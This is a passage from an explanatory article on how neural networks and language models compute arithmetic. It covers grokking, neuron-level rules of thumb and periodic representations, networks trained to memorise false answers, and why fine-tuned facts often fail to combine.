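Failing to find a simple method is also weak evidence that there is none. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), the mixture appeared because those analyses used a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication showed that the network converts multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 can be found by adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5.

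### Why generalisation can come late

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could track how it developed. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training problems. Over the next 8,000, the rotation method gradually formed, but performance on held-out problems stayed poor. The memorised answers then faded, and held-out accuracy rose sharply. The researchers detected the middle phase by removing the five frequencies and scoring the network on its training problems. The removal lowered the score more and more as the phase went on, so the network was coming to rely on rotation even for answers it had memorised. It scored poorly on fresh samples even though the procedure was already largely in place, as in the networks that Liu and Lu trained on wrong labels.

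They attribute the change mainly to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because rotation needs smaller weights than storage does. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between a memorising part of the network and a generalising one. But weight decay is not always necessary, since the million-step run by Power and colleagues did not use it.

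Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe the competition as a race. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and recorded how many passes each took to generalise. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same networks on random answers containing an equal amount of information. Memorisation took approximately

12.07 · e^(11.11f) passes,

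where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill. A network in which f is 0.4 needs about 1,000 passes, while one four times as large, with f at 0.1, needs about 37.

The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger networks generalised before they could memorise, even when they had enough capacity to store every answer, so they showed no delay in generalisation. The largest networks memorised first and generalised later, which is called grokking. Both memorisation and generalisation took less time as network size increased, but memorisation time fell faster.

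Song and Ye used trends from smaller problem spaces to predict that beyond a modulus of about 168, no size of network would grok consistently. At 197 and 199, no size they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. The race does not predict the exact size at which grokking begins, and the time to generalise may include some memorising. They also did not test fine-tuned language models. A large model's spare capacity would favour memorising first, but it also starts with skills that these networks had to learn from scratch.

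### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models trained on general text may do arithmetic less systematically. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models, mainly Llama3-8B, on arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They found that about 200 neurons in each middle and later layer were enough to explain most correct answers. Many of these neurons each follow a simple rule. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range.

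A few such rules can together identify an answer. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, a group of neurons favours results ending in 8, and another neuron favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the known types of rule, which include ranges, remainders, digit patterns and whether the two numbers are identical.

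To test whether the model depends on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply. When the model made a mistake, it usually had enough relevant neurons, but they raised the score of the right answer too little.

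Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a collection of partial rules, rather than a robust algorithm or a table of memorised sums. A model with such rules can score well on fresh samples from the range of numbers the rules cover, even if they don't work for all numbers. Pythia-6.9B's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, and these show that the rules accumulated gradually and did not replace an earlier method.

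Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion from largely the same models. They found that the models represent numbers on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, combined with a straight line for overall size. A model still had most of the information it needed for addition when they replaced its internal representation of a number with one calculated from this description. They propose that the models add by rotation, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they say rotation may be only one of several methods the models use.

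Later work suggests that the two accounts partly describe the same neurons. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) identified 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that are important for addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 95% to 24%, whereas switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group works out the sum within its own period. Neurons that seem to follow separate rules of thumb, such as one that responds when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, may therefore be part of a more systematic method, at least for addition. Nikankin and colleagues also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

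The same 28 neurons also handle questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues transferred internal activity from month questions that the model had answered wrongly into ordinary addition problems. In 63% of cases, the model then gave the correct sum, so its mistake had come from converting the sum to a month. A score on the month questions would not distinguish errors in addition from errors in conversion.

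### How a network stores wrong answers

Du and colleagues trained an addition model that stored about 2,000 false totals without losing accuracy on held-out sums. They wanted to know whether the model skipped the calculation for the false examples or still calculated the true answer and then overrode it. To find out, they used the logit lens, which reads the activity of an intermediate layer as if it were the final one.

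At the third of the model's four layers, the logit lens gave the true first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the false one for about 10%. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model therefore did at least part of the calculation before overriding it. Adding the thousands digits and ignoring any carry would also give the right first digit about half the time, so the result does not show that the model had finished the sum. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model usually completed the true total.

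Their second task used invented facts about people. If Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen, the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" is Helen. The model trained on the separate facts and on 6,400 such questions, some with a random wrong name as the answer. For the questions with wrong answers, a linear probe recovered the correct name just over 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

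When Du and colleagues removed the traces of the intermediate person, Drew, from the model's activity, the model also became worse at recalling the false answers. A table of stored answers would not need Drew, so the memorisation must have built on the reasoning steps.

In the addition model, the change could be traced to individual neurons. For example, the model memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, whose true total is 7564. One neuron normally responds to totals between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. After memorisation, its activity on this sum fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its broader pattern of activity stayed much the same. Restoring the neurons' earlier activity sharply reduced recall of the false answers and barely affected held-out sums. This helps explain why memorising thousands of wrong answers did so little harm.

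The same sequence appeared in a larger network with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture. All these networks were trained from scratch, so the experiments do not show whether fine-tuning a pretrained model stores wrong answers in the same way.

### Facts that a model can recall but not use

Information can also be present in a network without reaching the part of the computation that needs it. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) call this the knowing-using gap in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*. They fine-tuned models on biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly did not know. For example, they used the facts that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

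This test measures whether a model can combine what it has memorised. It is not a fresh-sample test, because fine-tuning included only questions about single facts. To find out where the failure arises, the researchers copied the model's internal activity for the entity named in the question from one layer to another and let the computation continue. This adds no information from outside the model. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biomedical facts.

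| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a single fact | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Combining two facts | 7.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Combining, with written reasoning | 13.2 | 28.8 | 39.0 |
| Combining, with activity copied from an unrelated fact | 15.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 |
| Combining, with the model's own activity moved | 44.0 | 54.2 | 50.4 |

Moving the activity helped far more than inserting activity from an unrelated fact, so most of the gain did not come simply from disturbing the network. But the last row is an upper limit, because the researchers used the correct answers to find the most effective layers. The largest model also recovered much of the loss without any intervention when it wrote out its reasoning.

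Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stores new facts in early or late layers, while the middle layers combine them. Once the model can recall a fact, the training error is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact to other layers. They tested this idea by adding a training objective that makes a middle layer resemble a later one at the entity's position. Accuracy on combined questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about 20% in two Llama models, with no loss of recall. This is stronger support than the copying experiment because the trained models needed no intervention during the test.

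Du and colleagues' model could combine facts almost perfectly, but its training had included thousands of two-step questions. When no training sample requires combining facts, learning to combine them seems to be much harder than storing them.

### Limits of the internal evidence

A probe can find information that the network does not use. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it combines the two inputs to a month question by ordinary addition, not by moving around that circle. The addition happens in layer 18 at the final position in the text, where the circle does not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25. This caution applies more to the probes of puzzle-trained models than to the beliefs decoded from the flight models, which the researchers also tested by intervention.

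Interventions give better evidence, but they can put a network into a state that would never occur naturally. When Feucht and colleagues changed the sum inside the model, they had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original. They take this as a sign that other parts of the network also influence the answer. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can represent numbers similarly and still differ fundamentally in function, so similar representations do not guarantee similar computation.

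Full accounts of a learned procedure exist mainly for small tasks, where a tester can try every problem. An account would be far more valuable for eight-person logic puzzles, but probes of models trained on these puzzles reveal much less than a full procedure. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a single layer, and they expect larger models to require automated methods.
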